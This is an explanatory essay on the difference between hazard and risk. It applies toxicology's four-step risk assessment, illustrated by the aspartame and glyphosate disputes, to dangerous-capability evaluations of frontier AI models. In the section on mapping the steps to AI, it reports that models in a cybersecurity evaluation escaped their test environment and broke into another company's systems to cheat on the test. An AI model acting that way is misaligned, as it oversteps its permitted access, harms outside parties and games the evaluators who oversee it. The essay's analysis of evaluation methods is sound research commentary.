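# Hazard and Risk in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

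## Hazard, exposure and risk, and what an AI capability evaluation tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. AI companies run these tests on their frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and so do government institutes and outside specialists. The public hears of the results as scores, or as announcements that a model has reached some level of ability. Whether such an announcement shows how much danger the model poses depends on the difference between hazard and risk, which toxicologists and safety engineers worked out long before AI evaluations existed.

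A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Drain cleaner is a hazard because it can burn a child's throat. Exposure is how much, how often and by what route people come into contact with the hazard. A bottle on a locked shelf in a flat without children exposes almost nobody, while the same bottle left open on a bathroom floor exposes any toddler who crawls past. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, given the actual exposure. Moving the bottle to the shelf lowers the risk but not the hazard, because the liquid is just as corrosive. A chemist who finds the liquid corrosive has learned something useful but still cannot say how many children will swallow it this year.

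### The four steps of risk assessment

The standard account of how to get from hazard to risk comes from the U.S. National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field usually call the Red Book. Congress had passed many new laws on chemicals and health during the 1970s, and the agencies that applied them got into bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress then called for a study of how the agencies assessed risk, which led to the Red Book. It splits risk assessment into four steps, which the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* later restated.

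In the first step, hazard identification, assessors determine whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition, such as cancer or a birth defect. In theory the answer is yes or no, but human data settle the question for few chemicals. Studies of human populations provide the most convincing evidence, but that evidence is the hardest to gather. Animal tests are the most common source. Assessors use quick cell tests and comparisons of molecular structure with known carcinogens mainly to pick out chemicals for closer study. The National Research Council counted fewer than 30 agents with a definite link to cancer in humans, compared with about 1,500 that reportedly caused it in animals. Scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances.

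The next step, dose-response assessment, relates the size of the dose to the incidence of the effect. Assessors usually have to use data from experiments designed for the previous step. In a typical animal test of the time, one group received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group received half of that, and a control group received none. High doses make the test less likely to miss a real carcinogen, but they provide regulators with little information about the much smaller doses that people encounter. Even the largest experiment then on record, with 24,000 animals, could only measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, whereas regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Assessors therefore fit a mathematical curve to the data and extend it to lower doses. Several curves fit equally well at high doses but diverge widely at low ones, so the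 choice between them depends on biological plausibility and, in part, on policy.

Exposure assessment describes how many people come into contact with the agent, by what route, and how intensely, how often and for how long. It can also cover hypothetical exposures, such as those that would follow the release of a new chemical.

Risk characterization combines the results of the earlier steps and states the uncertainty. Let N(d) be the number of people who receive dose d, and r(d) the extra probability of illness at that dose. The expected number of extra cases is the sum of N(d) × r(d) over all doses. For example, if a chemical adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer at a certain dose and a million people receive that dose, the expected number of extra cases is 10. If only 1,000 factory workers receive it, the expected number is 0.01. Hazard identification alone establishes only that r(d) is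 greater than zero for some d.

An assessment may stop after the first of the four steps if the assessors find no adverse effect, or if an agency decides to act without further analysis, either for policy reasons or because a statute requires it. The decision to act is part of risk management, where officials weigh the assessment against costs, engineering constraints, and political and social concerns.

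### What the IARC groups rank

The best-known hazard assessments come from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its *Monographs*, published since the early 1970s, deal almost entirely with hazard identification. The preamble to IARC's *Some Aromatic Amines and Related Compounds* (2021), which sets out the current rules, defines a cancer hazard as an agent that is capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at some level of exposure. The series title referred to carcinogenic "risks" until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards".

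For each agent, a working group of scientists weighs evidence on cancer in humans, evidence on cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence on how the agent acts on cells and tissues. The scientists then use fixed rules to assign the agent to a group based on the strength of the evidence.

| Group | Verdict | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals with strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans |
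| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited evidence in humans, with sufficient evidence in animals or strong mechanistic evidence |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Generally just one of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence that fits none of the other groups, often because of large gaps in research |

Under these rules, an agent's group does not depend on how many cancers it causes. A weak carcinogen that epidemiologists have studied thoroughly belongs in Group 1, while a potent one that hardly anyone has studied may be placed in Group 2B or Group 3. For the same reason, being in Group 3 does not mean an agent is safe, as IARC states. IARC (2015) still listed a Group 4 for agents that are probably not carcinogenic. Under the newer rules, a working group can instead add a sentence saying that an agent is well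 studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity.

Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, but smoking is a far greater cancer threat. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about 20-fold, while each additional 50 grams of processed meat a day is associated with an 18% rise in the risk of colorectal cancer. Estimates for 2012 put cancer deaths from tobacco smoke at about one million a year and those from high consumption of processed meat at about 34,000, a ratio of roughly 30 to 1. Neither the 18% figure nor the death tolls can be derived from the group number, because the first is a dose-response result and the second also require data on how much people smoke and eat. The shared classification caused a good deal of confusion in October 2015. Full Fact's *Processed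 meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* quotes the Daily Mail's claim that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". WHO was still explaining that the shared group does not mean equal danger in *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026).

IARC publishes its groups without a risk estimate, although they are easy to misread. It names hazards even where the risk looks low because, it says, exposure may be widespread at low levels, and in many populations nobody knows how high it is. The agency expects a hazard verdict to lead to some action, either directly or through someone else's risk assessment, but it makes no recommendations on regulation itself. Its verdicts on the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate, the subjects of the next two sections, appeared to clash with those of other expert bodies. One side may have judged hazard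 and the other risk, as is commonly said, but each case needs checking because two bodies can also disagree about the hazard.

### What evaluators of AI models do

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is much newer. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating models for extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues turned it into working tests of hacking, self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to spread copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. Jin, Zhang and colleagues recount this work in *FUSE* (2026). This line of research separates what a model can do from its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Alignment includes propensity, a model's tendency to use a capability unprompted.

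Evaluators now rely on four main kinds of test. The cheapest is the question set, or benchmark. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, tests knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or computer attack. Evaluators can run a benchmark quickly and compare many models on it, but a good score shows only that the model can answer questions. In agent tasks, the model uses tools in a computer environment to carry out a series of steps, such as finding a weakness in a test network and exploiting it. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model at length to find out how much dangerous help they can get from it. Human trials, also known as uplift studies, measure uplift, which is the difference in success between people who have access to the model and people who have only the tools they had before.

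Companies combine these tests in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common approaches:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that the company already considered safe to release, the company infers that the new one is acceptable too.
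- A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views of what holds attackers back. If novices fail mostly for want of laboratory skill, evaluators check whether the model can make up for that lack.
- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of an attack in a safe imitation, with and without the model, and measures how much more often they succeed.

These approaches differ in how far they go beyond hazard identification. A relative assessment relies on what the company knew or assumed about the older model's risk. A bottleneck assessment depends on whether the experts found the right bottleneck. A threat simulation comes closest to a dose-response result. The Frontier Model Forum holds that it can quantify risk, which seems too generous if the simulation is used alone. If the success rate rises from 5% to 15%, for example, there are ten more successes per hundred attempts,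 but the trial doesn't measure how many attempts people will make. That estimate has to come from threat modelling, the separate work of identifying who might attack, how, and with what resources. The forum also treats threat modelling as the foundation of any assessment.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Like toxicologists who give animals high doses, evaluators push conditions to an extreme so that a negative result is informative. Toxicologists have long argued over whether very high doses overwhelm the body's normal defences and cause tumours that would never appear at ordinary doses. Critics could similarly object that a heavily elicited model has little in common with the one that ordinary customers use. This objection is weaker for AI because a determined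 attacker will work hard to get the most out of a model, whereas people don't try to consume a harmful dose of a carcinogen.

Jin and colleagues recently defined dangerous capability as how far a model can help a "black-box adversary" get towards misuse. Such an adversary can send the model queries but cannot look inside it. Jin and colleagues add that measuring this ability does not measure realized harm, which also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and what filters act on the output. So the definition is at least intended to describe hazard rather than risk.

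Their measurements, however, mix hazard with safeguards. They scored 12 commercial models on chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to a persistent automated attacker, and how usable the harmful content was when a model complied. Knowledge is almost purely a hazard. Resistance is a property of the safeguards, meaning the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the more resistant models did not produce less usable content when they complied. The researchers also counted replies that a provider's servers had silently dropped, 78.6% of them in the most extreme case, although they list output filtering as one of the things that separate capability from realized harm.

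A made-up example shows how much this mixing matters. Suppose one model gives nothing usable on 95% of harmful requests and scores 80 out of 100 for severity on the rest, while another gives nothing usable on 50% and scores 40 on the rest. If a refusal counts as zero, the first averages 4 points per request and the second 20. The first model is worse by the severity of its usable answers, but the second is worse by its average score across all requests. Neither figure estimates real-world harm. The researchers' automated judge gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did, so they use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk.

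### Carrying the four steps over to AI

The obvious way to apply the Red Book to AI misuse is to treat capability as the hazard, and to treat access, actors, their intent and their targets' defences as exposure.

| Step | For a chemical | For misuse of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can the agent cause cancer? | Can the model do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm? |
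| Dose-response assessment | How does incidence change with dose? | How much more often do attackers succeed as they get more or better help? |
| Exposure assessment | Who meets the agent, how much and how often? | Who has access, what do they intend, and how well defended are the targets? |
| Risk characterization | How many cases, with what uncertainty? | How much harm, how likely, with what uncertainty? |

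Safety engineers work in a similar order. They first identify hazards and hazardous events, then assess, control and monitor the risk of each, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. The paper treats a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous event, which is only the starting point of an assessment. It wants developers to build a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and much of that context is exposure. Companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. A risk threshold would be a level of estimated harm and would also require the other three steps.

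The analogy between carcinogens and AI models is imperfect. A model's power to help an attacker depends on who the attacker is, far more than a chemical's power to cause cancer depends on who is exposed to it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, pictures each actor on a partly built ladder below a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. The actor's existing expertise, money, materials and staff are rungs, and AI may add some of the missing ones. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds a rung for a state with centrifuges but does almost nothing for a person without them. On this view, even a hazard result is incomplete until the evaluators say whom the model would help. The essay also asks evaluators to report whether the same capability would strengthen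 the defence, which assessors of a carcinogen rarely need to consider.

Safeguards are also hard to classify as limits on hazard or exposure. A filter on a company's servers clearly limits exposure, like the lock on the cupboard. Refusal training changes the model itself, which is more like diluting the drain cleaner, but it also seems best counted as a limit on exposure because the underlying ability usually remains and a user may find a way to it. How well these limits hold depends on the release condition, which is whether the developer offers the model to trusted partners only, to the general public, or as open weights that anyone can download and modify.

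The mapping fits least well when no human attacker is involved. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Access and weak defences still mattered, but the models' own propensity took the place of a malicious user's intent. The test also created a real exposure while the evaluators were still trying to identify the hazard, which could hardly happen when testing saccharin on rats.

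This mapping is a proposal, and the AI cases in later sections will show where it works and where it fails. The two chemical disputes come first because the four steps are normally used to assess chemicals. The question in every case is which of the four steps an expert body, company or institute has actually carried out when it announces a test result.

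## Aspartame: two WHO verdicts on the same day

Aspartame is an artificial sweetener that manufacturers have put in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt and cough drops since the 1980s. On July 14, 2023, two expert bodies published verdicts on it. IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B). The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), kept aspartame's acceptable daily intake, the range it considers safe to consume each day, at 0 to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One press release, IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), announced both results.

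Both bodies explained that IARC had judged the hazard and JECFA the risk. That is mostly right, but JECFA also found the evidence for the hazard less convincing than IARC did, and its intake limit depends on that judgment.

### What each body was asked

IARC asked 25 scientists from 12 countries whether aspartame can cause cancer by any route of exposure, including inhalation by factory workers. They met in Lyon from June 6 to 13. JECFA's experts met in Geneva from June 27 to July 6 and asked only whether aspartame in food is safe at the amounts people eat. They considered diabetes, stroke and other illnesses as well as cancer.

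The two panels had access to largely the same studies, according to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023), partly because the European Food Safety Authority had already put many unpublished ones online. Three of JECFA's experts observed the Lyon meeting, and staff from each programme attended the other's meeting, according to IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024). IARC also told JECFA its result in confidence. The verdicts are therefore unlikely to differ because one panel missed an important study.

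### The daily limit and what people consume

JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023) traces the limit to a rat experiment that Ishii and colleagues published in 1981. The rats ate up to 4,000 mg of aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day for 104 weeks, and JECFA found no adverse effect even at the highest dose. It divided 4,000 by 100, a customary margin for differences between rats and people and among people, to get a limit of 40 mg per kilogram. An adult who weighs 70 kg may therefore consume up to 2,800 mg a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 mg, so that adult would reach the limit at about 9 to 14 cans a day, assuming no aspartame from other food.

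JECFA had kept this limit since the early 1980s but did not estimate how much aspartame people consume until 2023, when it used dietary studies from five of WHO's six regions. The table converts JECFA's upper estimates into cans for a 70 kg adult and a 20 kg child.

| | mg per kg a day | mg a day | Cans a day (at 300 or 200 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, adult | 40 | 2,800 | 9.3 to 14 |
| Heavy consumption, adult | 12 | 840 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
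| Average consumption, adult | 5 | 350 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Limit, child | 40 | 800 | 2.7 to 4 |
| Heavy consumption, child | 20 | 400 | 1.3 to 2 |
| Average consumption, child | 10 | 200 | 0.7 to 1 |

None of the estimates exceeds the limit, although intake among the children who consume the most reaches half of it. JECFA had no data from WHO's African region but thought intakes there were unlikely to be higher than elsewhere. It concluded that aspartame in the diet "does not pose a health concern".

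JECFA's calculation differs from the Red Book's last step, which sums expected cases. IARC and JECFA told journalists that JECFA's risk assessments determine the probability of harm, yet JECFA published no probability of cancer at any dose. It took a dose at which rats came to no harm, divided it by a safety factor and checked that people consume less than the result. In effect, it treated the extra probability of illness as zero for every dose up to that limit. That is reasonable only if the studies that link smaller doses to cancer are wrong or misleading.

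### Liver cancer and diet drinks

IARC put aspartame in Group 2B because of three studies of liver cancer, which IARC's *Aspartame* (2024) describes. The researchers asked people how many artificially sweetened drinks they had, rather than measuring aspartame directly. IARC's panel accepted the answers as a stand-in for aspartame intake because aspartame was then the main sweetener in such drinks.

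The first study followed people in ten European countries. Each additional 330 ml serving a week was associated with a 6% higher risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. There were few cases (151 according to IARC, 101 according to JECFA). The second study pooled two groups of Americans and found a link only among people with diabetes, and only in the first 12 years of follow-up. The third, also American, found a link with deaths from liver cancer, but only in men who had never smoked, and the link weakened once the researchers adjusted for body mass index.

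People often switch to diet drinks because they are overweight or diabetic, and both conditions raise the risk of liver cancer. All three studies accounted for diabetes, but the panel still could not rule out bias or confounding, in which some other difference between the groups explains the result. It therefore called the human evidence "limited", which was enough for Group 2B.

JECFA also considered the European study and the pooled American one. It noted that no single type of cancer showed a consistent link with aspartame across studies, and it called the human evidence "not convincing". IARC and JECFA explain that JECFA uses this term where IARC would write "limited", so their assessments of the human data differed mainly in wording.

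The verdicts are also compatible. IARC reported a suspicion that it could neither confirm nor dismiss, and JECFA decided that it was too weak to justify a lower limit. Francesco Branca, WHO's director of nutrition and food safety, said in the press release that safety was not a major concern at common doses but that the possible effects needed better studies.

Dose does not explain why the two verdicts are compatible, however, because the human studies do not fit the idea that aspartame causes cancer only in amounts nobody drinks. The European study found its 6% increase in risk for one serving a week, whereas the limit allows an adult 65 to 98 cans a week. If the link were causal and the same increase applied to each further serving, one can a day would raise the risk by about 50% (1.06 to the seventh power is 1.50).

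A French study of about 100,000 people, NutriNet-Santé, points the same way. It recorded aspartame from all foods, by brand, and so measured exposure much better than the liver cancer studies did, though it did not examine liver cancer separately. Its higher consumers averaged only 47 mg a day, at most a quarter of a can, and had a 15% higher risk of cancer overall than people who consumed none. IARC and JECFA acknowledge that the associations appeared at exposures 20 or 40 times below the daily limit. If they were causal, staying under the limit would not protect anyone, so JECFA could keep the limit only because it was not convinced by them. It had reasons to doubt them, since the increase was nearly as large among people who averaged 3 mg a day, which is odd if aspartame was the cause, and the link lost statistical significance in the participants with the best dietary records.

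### Doubts about the hazard itself

The two bodies differed more over the animal studies. JECFA reviewed 12 experiments that gave rats or mice aspartame by mouth. Only three found more cancer, all by Morando Soffritti and colleagues at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. In one of them, liver cancer in male mice rose steadily from 5.1% in the undosed group to 18.1% at the highest dose. JECFA pointed out that the laboratory's undosed male mice had previously developed this cancer at rates from 0% to 26.3%.

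It also objected that the institute let animals live until they died naturally, because old rodents develop many cancers anyway. This is more a reason for caution than a refutation, since the undosed animals grew old too. JECFA gave more weight to the rat study by Ishii and colleagues, which came close to modern testing standards and found no increase in cancer. Independent examiners had rechecked its tissue samples and agreed.

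JECFA's limit would have been much lower if it had accepted the Italian results. In one experiment, in which dosing began before the rats were born, mammary cancer occurred in 5.3% of undosed females, 7.1% of those on 20 mg per kilogram a day and 15.7% of those on 100 mg. If JECFA had taken the rise at 100 mg as real, treated 20 mg as the highest harmless dose and divided by the usual safety factor of 100, the limit would have been 0.2 mg per kilogram a day. For a 70 kg adult, that is 14 mg a day, less than a tenth of the aspartame in a can. The actual limit is 200 times higher, so JECFA's verdict on risk depends on a judgement about the hazard.

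IARC's panel had misgivings about the same three experiments. It questioned some of the lymphoma diagnoses and noted that the researchers had not adjusted for litters. Pups from one litter share genes, so tumours in several siblings are weaker evidence than tumours in the same number of unrelated animals. The majority called the animal evidence "limited". A minority considered it sufficient and wanted aspartame in Group 2A, probably carcinogenic. JECFA found "no concern for carcinogenicity in animals" from aspartame taken by mouth. Even allowing for their different vocabularies, the two bodies disagreed, since IARC found weak evidence of a hazard and JECFA saw no cause for concern.

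They also disagreed about another question of hazard, how aspartame could cause cancer. Both accepted that digestion breaks it down completely, so no intact aspartame reaches the bloodstream. The products are phenylalanine, aspartic acid and methanol, which people also absorb from ordinary food. IARC's panel nevertheless found "consistent and coherent" evidence from laboratory experiments that aspartame causes oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that can damage cells. JECFA thought those experiments were poorly designed. It added that longer animal studies had not found the tissue damage that prolonged oxidative stress should cause, and concluded that no plausible mechanism was known.

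The argument over the animal data continued after the full reports came out. Landrigan, Straif and colleagues (2025), in *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies*, called IARC's verdict baffling because IARC's own summary states that aspartame "caused" several kinds of tumour in rats and mice. They also replied to the point about litters, saying that in the rat experiment that began before birth, each dose group received no more than one male and one female pup from any litter. That would reduce the litter problem in that experiment, but it does not answer the questions about diagnoses. Landrigan and colleagues sit on the Ramazzini Institute's scientific advisory board and so have a stake in its reputation. They suggest that something other than dispassionate science may have guided IARC, but they offer no evidence. IARC's final volume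 of 2024 still lists all three kinds of evidence as limited. If the critics are right, IARC should have put aspartame in a higher group, and JECFA would have to reconsider its limit.

### How the press and the public read the verdicts

The joint release gave journalists both results, an explanation of the difference and the example of the cans, but headlines still tended to report only one result. The food industry magazine New Food ran *Aspartame “possibly carcinogenic to humans”, confirms WHO* (2023), while the technology site Gizmodo ran *The World Health Organization Says Aspartame Is Fine, Actually* (2023). The Gizmodo article did explain hazard and risk.

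Other outlets reported both verdicts but blurred the difference between them. Salon's *Does aspartame cause cancer* (2023) described the Group 2B label as critical to understanding "the precise level of danger", which the label does not indicate. *Aspartame* (2023), from Ireland's food regulator, the FSAI, explained the two bodies' roles correctly, but its opening sentence said that both had assessed "the risks".

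Comparisons with other members of Group 2B can make the same label sound frightening or silly. Ingredients Network's *JECFA expert committee reconfirms aspartame* reports that the International Sweeteners Association, a trade body, compared aspartame with kimchi and other pickled vegetables. Newspapers made similar comparisons after IARC put mobile-phone radiation in Group 2B in 2011. According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, phones seemed dangerous beside exhaust fumes and the insecticide DDT but harmless beside coffee and talcum powder.

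Research on IARC's wording suggests that many people attach a number to it. *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (Spedden and Ryan, 1992) reports a survey in which 76 graduate students of health management rated a "possible human carcinogen" on a scale from 0% (definitely does not cause cancer in humans) to 100% (definitely does). The average was 43%, but only three students gave an answer between 31 and 49. About a third chose 50%, perhaps to express ignorance. Eleven rated a "probable" carcinogen no higher than a "possible" one. IARC attaches no percentage to either word. The students were better placed than most people to understand the terms, so the general public may well find them harder.

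Added explanation may not calm readers much. Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 629 people to read one of three texts about mobile phones and cancer: an excerpt from IARC's original press release, the same excerpt with an added explanation, or a rewritten version. Both altered texts stressed that the possible cancer risk applied only to phones, not to phone masts or power lines. Perceived risk rose in all three groups, according to *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a summary by Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA. However, the explanations were about which devices the finding covered and gave no exposure limit comparable to JECFA's daily limit.

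Eurasia Review's opinion piece *Aspartame Hazard And Risk Assessment Results Released* praised the joint announcement as a model, while *Sweet relief*, in the trade publication Nutrition Insight, said consumers were "left confused". Neither had measured what the public understood. The announcement probably helped careful reporters, who could give the intake limit alongside IARC's label without waiting weeks for a second body to respond. It is harder to tell whether it helped their readers, and New Food noted that headlines about aspartame's possible dangers had appeared before the release. A fair test would give some people IARC's label alone and others the joint release, then ask both groups how likely they thought a daily can of diet soda was to harm them.

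## Glyphosate: why the cancer agencies and the pesticide regulators disagree

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used herbicide and the active ingredient in Roundup, made by Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. Americans have applied about 1.6 billion kilograms of glyphosate since the mid-1970s, much of it on crops engineered to survive spraying. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the people in a US health survey had measurable amounts in their urine. Farm workers have the highest exposure, mostly through the skin.

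IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans, in March 2015. Several regulators then published verdicts that sound like the opposite.

| Body | Date | Verdict on cancer | What the wording concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | March 2015 | "Probably carcinogenic to humans" | Hazard |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | November 2015 | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" | Hazard |
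| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues | 2016 | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans from exposure through the diet" | Risk, from food only |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | September 2016 | "Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at doses relevant to risk assessment | Hazard, within a range of doses |
| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | 2017, 2022 and 2026 | Evidence does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen | Hazard |

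In 1991, EPA had already called glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. It repeated that view in 2017, 2019 and 2020, although a federal appeals court threw out the 2020 decision in 2022. *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) recounts this history.

### The usual explanation

People often explain this split, and the one over aspartame, by saying that IARC judges hazard and regulators judge risk. NC State's advice page *EPA Concludes Glyphosate Is Not Likely to Be Carcinogenic to Humans* describes IARC as judging hazard. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, gave a careful version of the explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to EFSA’s conclusions on glyphosate safety*, saying that EFSA mainly asks whether a pesticide poses an unacceptable risk when used as approved.

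That describes the bodies' jobs fairly, but it doesn't fit their conclusions about cancer. EFSA's sentence is about a hazard. ECHA's committee also judges hazard, because it classifies substances by what they can do. In its May 2022 opinion, it found no case for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen but kept the existing classifications for serious eye damage and toxicity to aquatic life (ECHA, 2022). Low exposure therefore can't explain why glyphosate has those classifications but not one for cancer.

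The distinction between hazard and risk does explain the conclusion of the FAO/WHO meeting, the pesticide counterpart of the committee that assessed aspartame. Its experts found that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats, could not rule out that it does in mice at very high doses, and still thought a cancer risk from food unlikely. IARC could accept these findings without changing its classification. EPA's verdict is harder to classify. Its 2016 wording limits the "not likely" to "the doses relevant to human health risk assessment", as quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours biotechnology. EPA therefore left open whether much larger doses might cause cancer.

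Scientists who worked on the EU assessment have written that a hazard is intrinsic to a substance, so every evaluation should find the same one. They also note that IARC and the United Nations classification system, which the EU follows, define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence of cancer in the same way. When they compared IARC and EU verdicts on 53 pesticides, only about half matched. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11, so it is unlikely that IARC looks stricter merely because it ignores exposure.

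### Different products and different studies

EFSA's critics, who included nine of the 17 members of IARC's panel, published a detailed account of the other causes of the disagreement in 2016, and the EU assessors published theirs in 2017. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since three of the critics were advising a law firm in the Roundup lawsuits and the assessors were defending their own work.

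The two bodies disagree partly because they assessed different things. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and left the finished products to national authorities, whereas IARC considered glyphosate and the products together. Products such as Roundup also contain surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help the spray stick to leaves and penetrate them. Some of these, the polyethoxylated tallowamines, are several orders of magnitude more toxic to cells than glyphosate is. The EU assessors point out that many of the laboratory studies in IARC's report were negative for glyphosate but positive for a product containing it. A product could therefore be hazardous even if its active ingredient is not.

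This difference matters most for the human studies, because farmers spray formulated products rather than pure glyphosate. It explains much less of the disagreement over the rodent experiments, because both bodies relied mainly on studies in which rats or mice ate glyphosate itself.

IARC and the regulators did not have all the same rodent studies, however. Manufacturers had paid for nearly all of the studies and submitted them to regulators in confidence. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so its panel worked from summaries that EPA and the FAO/WHO meeting had published years earlier. The panel based its assessment on two studies in mice and five in rats. EFSA had the full reports and counted five more studies as valid, two in mice and three in rats.

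The EU assessors argue that the extra studies made it easier to see which tumour increases were flukes, because a real effect should recur at similar doses in the same strain of animal. The critics reply that two of the extra studies showed a rising trend in kidney tumours with dose, one of these also showed a trend in haemangiosarcoma (a cancer of the blood vessels), and two studies showed a trend in malignant lymphoma. The missing studies therefore cannot fully explain IARC's verdict, because its defenders would reach the same verdict with them included.

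The critics' complaint about secrecy is stronger. Outside scientists could not check an assessment that relied on confidential reports, and most of its references to the open literature were blacked out in the public version. But IARC's panel could not check details that appeared only in the full reports. An industry-sponsored review put much of the tumour data online in 2015, which narrowed the gap in access but came too late for both panels to work from the same files.

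IARC and the EU assessors also relied on different evidence about DNA damage. The EU assessors gave most weight to tests in live mammals that followed standard guidelines. Animals dosed by mouth showed no damage, and the few positive results came from injections close to the lethal dose. IARC's panel found strong evidence of DNA damage and oxidative stress, and gave weight to published studies of human cells and of people exposed to glyphosate products. The critics say the EU's draft assessment, written in Germany, left these studies out of its discussion.

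### Counting tumours in mice

The two sides disagreed most sharply about the statistics. IARC's panel relied on trend tests, which use all the dose groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. EFSA also wanted pairwise differences, meaning significantly more tumours in a particular dosed group than in the undosed animals. The same data can show a significant trend without a significant pairwise difference, or the reverse.

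Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice zero, low, medium and high doses of glyphosate, in equal steps, and find 0, 0, 1 and 3 kidney tumours respectively. One test compares only the high-dose and undosed groups. All three of their tumours would fall in the high-dose group by chance about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the result is not significant. A trend test uses all four groups. If the four tumours landed at random among the 200 mice, they would lean this strongly towards the higher doses only about 2% of the time, so the trend is significant.

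The critics say that trend tests are better for rare tumours, and that the guidelines EFSA itself cited recommend them. The EU assessors accept that some trends were significant but discount them because the increases appeared only in male mice, similar studies did not consistently find them, and some of the tumour rates were within the range seen in undosed mice in earlier experiments.

That last comparison is only as reliable as the earlier experiments. The critics say the cited records matched the mouse strain in only one of the disputed studies, which appeared more than ten years after the records were compiled. The assessors say they preferred records from the laboratory that ran each test, and used them for lymphoma and haemangiosarcoma where a study reported such records. The critics answer that EFSA gave no details of these records. The dispute would be easy to settle if the records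 were public.

Both sides are partly right about the role of chance in the rodent studies. Pathologists examine dozens of tissues in each sex, and 100 independent tests at the 5% level should produce about five false positives by chance. EPA adjusted its rodent statistics for this, according to Bayer's *EPA Findings*. But such adjustments also make a real increase in a rare tumour harder to detect, so they don't show which trends were false positives.

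The assessors also objected to the dose. The kidney and blood-vessel tumours became more common only in mice whose daily glyphosate intake was well over the recommended ceiling for such tests, 1,000 mg per kilogram of body weight. At those doses the assessors saw weight loss and changes in the bladder and liver, and they suspected that general poisoning had led to the tumours. The critics dispute that the mice were seriously poisoned. They would count an increase in deaths or severe illness as proof, but not slightly lower weight.

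The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hazard. EU classifiers ask whether a substance can cause tumours at doses that do not poison the animal in other ways. The EU assessors say that IARC's method has no such exclusion. If a chemical causes cancer only by first damaging an organ, IARC can classify it as a carcinogen and ECHA can decline to, even if both accept all the same results. Neither agency would need to know how much glyphosate people are exposed to.

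IARC clearly required less consistency than EFSA did. But Peter Jenkinson, a consultant to the chemical industry, was too harsh when he told the Science Media Centre that IARC let a single positive study outweigh many negative ones. The panel cited tumour increases in two mouse studies and two rat studies.

### Farmers and lymphoma

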